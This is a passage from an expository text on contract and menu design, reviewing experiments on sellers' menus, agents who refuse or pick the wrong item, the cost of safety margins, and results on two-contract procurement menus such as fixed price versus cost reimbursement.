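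The Cologne sellers mostly recognized when a menu was worth offering. Of 104 sellers, 74 offered one, and 66 of those set prices that would separate self-interested buyers. When low-value buyers valued A at 70 instead of 40, the best choice was to offer A alone, and only 37% of sellers posted a menu.

But their prices averaged 58 for A and 23 for B, well below the predicted ones. To find out why, Hoppe and Schmitz ran the same test with a computer that always made the buyer's most profitable choice. About as many sellers offered menus as before, but 46% of those menus were within two units of the best prices. Only one seller had come that close with human buyers. Evidently, many sellers could work out the best prices but charged people less because they expected some to refuse.

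### Agents who take the wrong item

In Cabrales and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the efficient agents who accepted the predicted menu chose low effort. They earned 10 points less than they would have with high effort, and the principal earned 215 less. The share fell to 21% with a more generous menu, which paid efficient agents 30 points more for high effort than for low. Inefficient agents almost never chose the wrong item, which would have lost them hundreds of points.

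Efficient agents chose low effort more often as the rounds went on, so carelessness doesn't explain their choices well. Cabrales and colleagues think the agents were punishing principals for stingy menus. When three agents competed for each job, only 5% of efficient agents chose low effort under the same menu, since the principal could hire someone else.

In the supply-chain experiment, buyers took the item just below their own in only 30 completed deals (7%). Those 30 choices account for about two thirds of the gap between the pairs' joint profits and the theoretical prediction. In a later experiment with a similar design, reported in *Strategic risk in contract design* (Sadrieh and Voigt, 2013), a low-cost buyer who took the medium-cost item lost 0.1, while the supplier lost 30.4.

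Some of these choices were deliberate too. Inderfurth and colleagues found that in about 3% of all rounds, buyers lied about their costs and then took the item that matched the lie, apparently to cover it up.

### Agents who refuse

Every menu in Cabrales and colleagues' experiment offered each type more than it would get by refusing, so every agent who refused turned down a profitable offer. Inefficient agents refused 39% of the time when they stood to gain 20 points by accepting, 17% when they stood to gain 35, and 5% when they stood to gain 75.

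Buyers in the supply-chain experiment refused 62 of 480 menus, or 13%. High-cost buyers, who gave up only 0.1 by refusing, made 52 of these refusals.

In Cologne, some of the refused prices may have been too high. But low-value buyers also refused 28% of offers from sellers who knew their type, so private information probably didn't cause the refusals. Similar refusals are common in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Hoppe and Schmitz estimate that their buyers disliked unequal deals, but less than ultimatum experiments suggest. Human buyers made 384 decisions, 85% of which were consistent with pure self-interest.

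Private information can even be useful when buyers sometimes refuse offers. In the version where low-value buyers valued A at 70, sellers who couldn't recognise high-value buyers rarely charged more than 70, and those buyers refused 7% of offers. Sellers who could recognise them often charged more, and the buyers refused 21% of offers.

### What a safety margin costs

The obvious fix is to pay each type a little more than the binding amount. Suppose the principal in the running example wants every type to prefer its own item to its next best choice by m. Type 1's reward must rise by m, type 2's by 2m and type 3's by 3m, because each raise makes that item more attractive to the type above. With equally likely types, this costs 2m on average. If m is 0.1, the rewards rise from 10.5, 12.5 and 13.5 to 10.6, 12.7 and 13.8, and her profit falls from 20.92 to 20.72. The tasks stay the same, since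 the extra pay doesn't depend on them.

Half of that cost is a raise of 0.1 for everyone, which makes type 1 more willing to join. It pays for itself if it cuts type 1's refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points. The other half keeps types 2 and 3 from taking the item below their own, and it pays for itself if it cuts such errors by about 10 percentage points.

A token margin may achieve neither, as the bonus of 0.1 in the supply-chain experiment suggests. Larger margins can raise the principal's earnings. If every agent had maximised its own earnings, principals would have earned an average of 442.5 points with Cabrales and colleagues' predicted menu and 425 with the more generous one. They actually earned 334 and 392. Principals seem to have learned this, since the generous menu made up 55% of offers in the last 20 rounds.

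Sadrieh and Voigt also advise suppliers to set larger incentives. In their experiment, suppliers could offer either a menu or a single contract, and they offered the menu 52% of the time. The share rose to 74% when the software limited buyers to taking their best item or refusing.

### Fewer items need fewer margins

Each item added to a menu needs its own margin, so a principal who worries about errors has a reason to offer fewer items. In the running example, the best two-item menu offers 4 units for 12 and 5.5 units for 13.5, and types 1 and 2 share the smaller job. Without any margin, the principal earns 20.75 from this menu, which is three quarters of the way from the earnings of the best single item to those of the full menu.

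| Margin | Three items | Two items | One item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.92 | 20.75 | 20.25 |
| 0.1 | 20.72 | 20.62 | 20.15 |
| 0.25 | 20.42 | 20.42 | 20.00 |
| 0.5 | 19.92 | 20.08 | 19.75 |

If agents need a margin of more than 0.25 to choose reliably, the principal does better with two items than with three.

### A fixed price or full reimbursement

The best-known result on short menus is in Rogerson's *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (2003). A buyer needs one unit of a good from a supplier that privately knows its initial cost and can lower it through effort. The buyer sees only the final cost. Her full menu would contain a continuum of contracts, each sharing costs in a different proportion. Rogerson's menu has two: a fixed price, under which the supplier keeps whatever it saves, and full reimbursement of the final cost, under which it has no reason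 to save anything.

He proves that this pair secures at least three quarters of the gain from the full menu. The gain is the buyer's average saving compared with reimbursing every supplier. The proof assumes that initial costs are uniformly distributed and that the cost of effort rises with the square of the saving.

For example, let initial costs be uniform between 100 and 140, and let a saving of y cost the supplier y²/40 in effort. The efficient saving is 20, at an effort cost of 10. Under the full menu, a supplier with an initial cost of 100 saves 20, one with an initial cost of 110 saves 10, and those at 120 or above save nothing. The buyer gains 1.67 on average. If she offers only a fixed price and cost reimbursement, she sets the fixed price at 100. Suppliers with initial costs up to 110 take it and save the full 20, and the rest choose reimbursement. Her average gain is 1.25, exactly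 three quarters of the gain from the full menu. If initial costs ran only from 100 to 110, the two-item menu would secure 86% of the full gain.

Most suppliers that take the fixed price clearly gain by doing so. For example, a supplier with an initial cost of 105 earns 5 from the fixed price and nothing from reimbursement, so a small error of judgment won't change its choice. But reimbursed suppliers only break even, so the buyer may need to pay them extra to keep them from refusing.

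### When low-cost suppliers are rare

The three-quarters guarantee depends heavily on the uniform distribution. In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington (2007) assume that a share z^δ of suppliers have costs in the lowest fraction z of the cost range. Setting δ = 1 gives Rogerson's uniform case, and a larger δ makes high costs more common. They also test a different pair of contracts, which keeps reimbursement but replaces the fixed price with a lump sum plus a fixed share of the final cost.

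The next table shows the percentage of the full menu's gain that each pair achieves. The cost range is 20 times the largest net saving that effort can produce.

| δ | Suppliers in the cheaper half of the range | Fixed price or reimbursement | Cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 91% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 77% |

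When most suppliers have high costs, the full menu uses cost sharing to get moderate savings from many of them. A supplier that accepts a fixed price makes the full efficient saving, but to attract high-cost suppliers, the buyer would have to set the price so high that low-cost ones made large profits. Cost sharing lets her pay the cheapest suppliers less than that.

Chu and Sappington prove that the cost-sharing pair secures more than 2/e (about 73.6%) of the full gain for every value of δ. They keep the quadratic cost of effort and the purchase of a single unit, and say that other cost functions and larger purchases remain to be studied. In simulations with bell-shaped cost distributions, the cost-sharing pair stayed above 2/e, while Rogerson's pair fell to about 1% of the full gain in an extreme case.

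### Other reasons for short menus

To calculate the full menu, the buyer must know how costly effort is for the supplier. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studies a buyer who doesn't know this and wants to keep her worst-case expected payment low. Letting the supplier choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement then does as well as any menu. In some cases other schemes match its worst-case payment, but any that does better in one situation does worse in another.

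Extra items may also add very little. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) studies electricity utilities that manage local energy projects and finds that letting a utility choose among cost-sharing policies typically brings minimal gains. Sadrieh and Voigt describe a laboratory study by Kalkanci and colleagues in which suppliers set quantity discounts for computerised buyers. The suppliers gained from one price break but gained less from additional ones.

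When effort is hidden, offering the agent a choice of contracts can hurt the principal. *Simple contracts* (2022) points out that, for any given effort, a risk-neutral agent picks the contract with the highest expected payment, which is also the one that costs the principal most. For some distributions of output, the principal's best menu is therefore a single contract.
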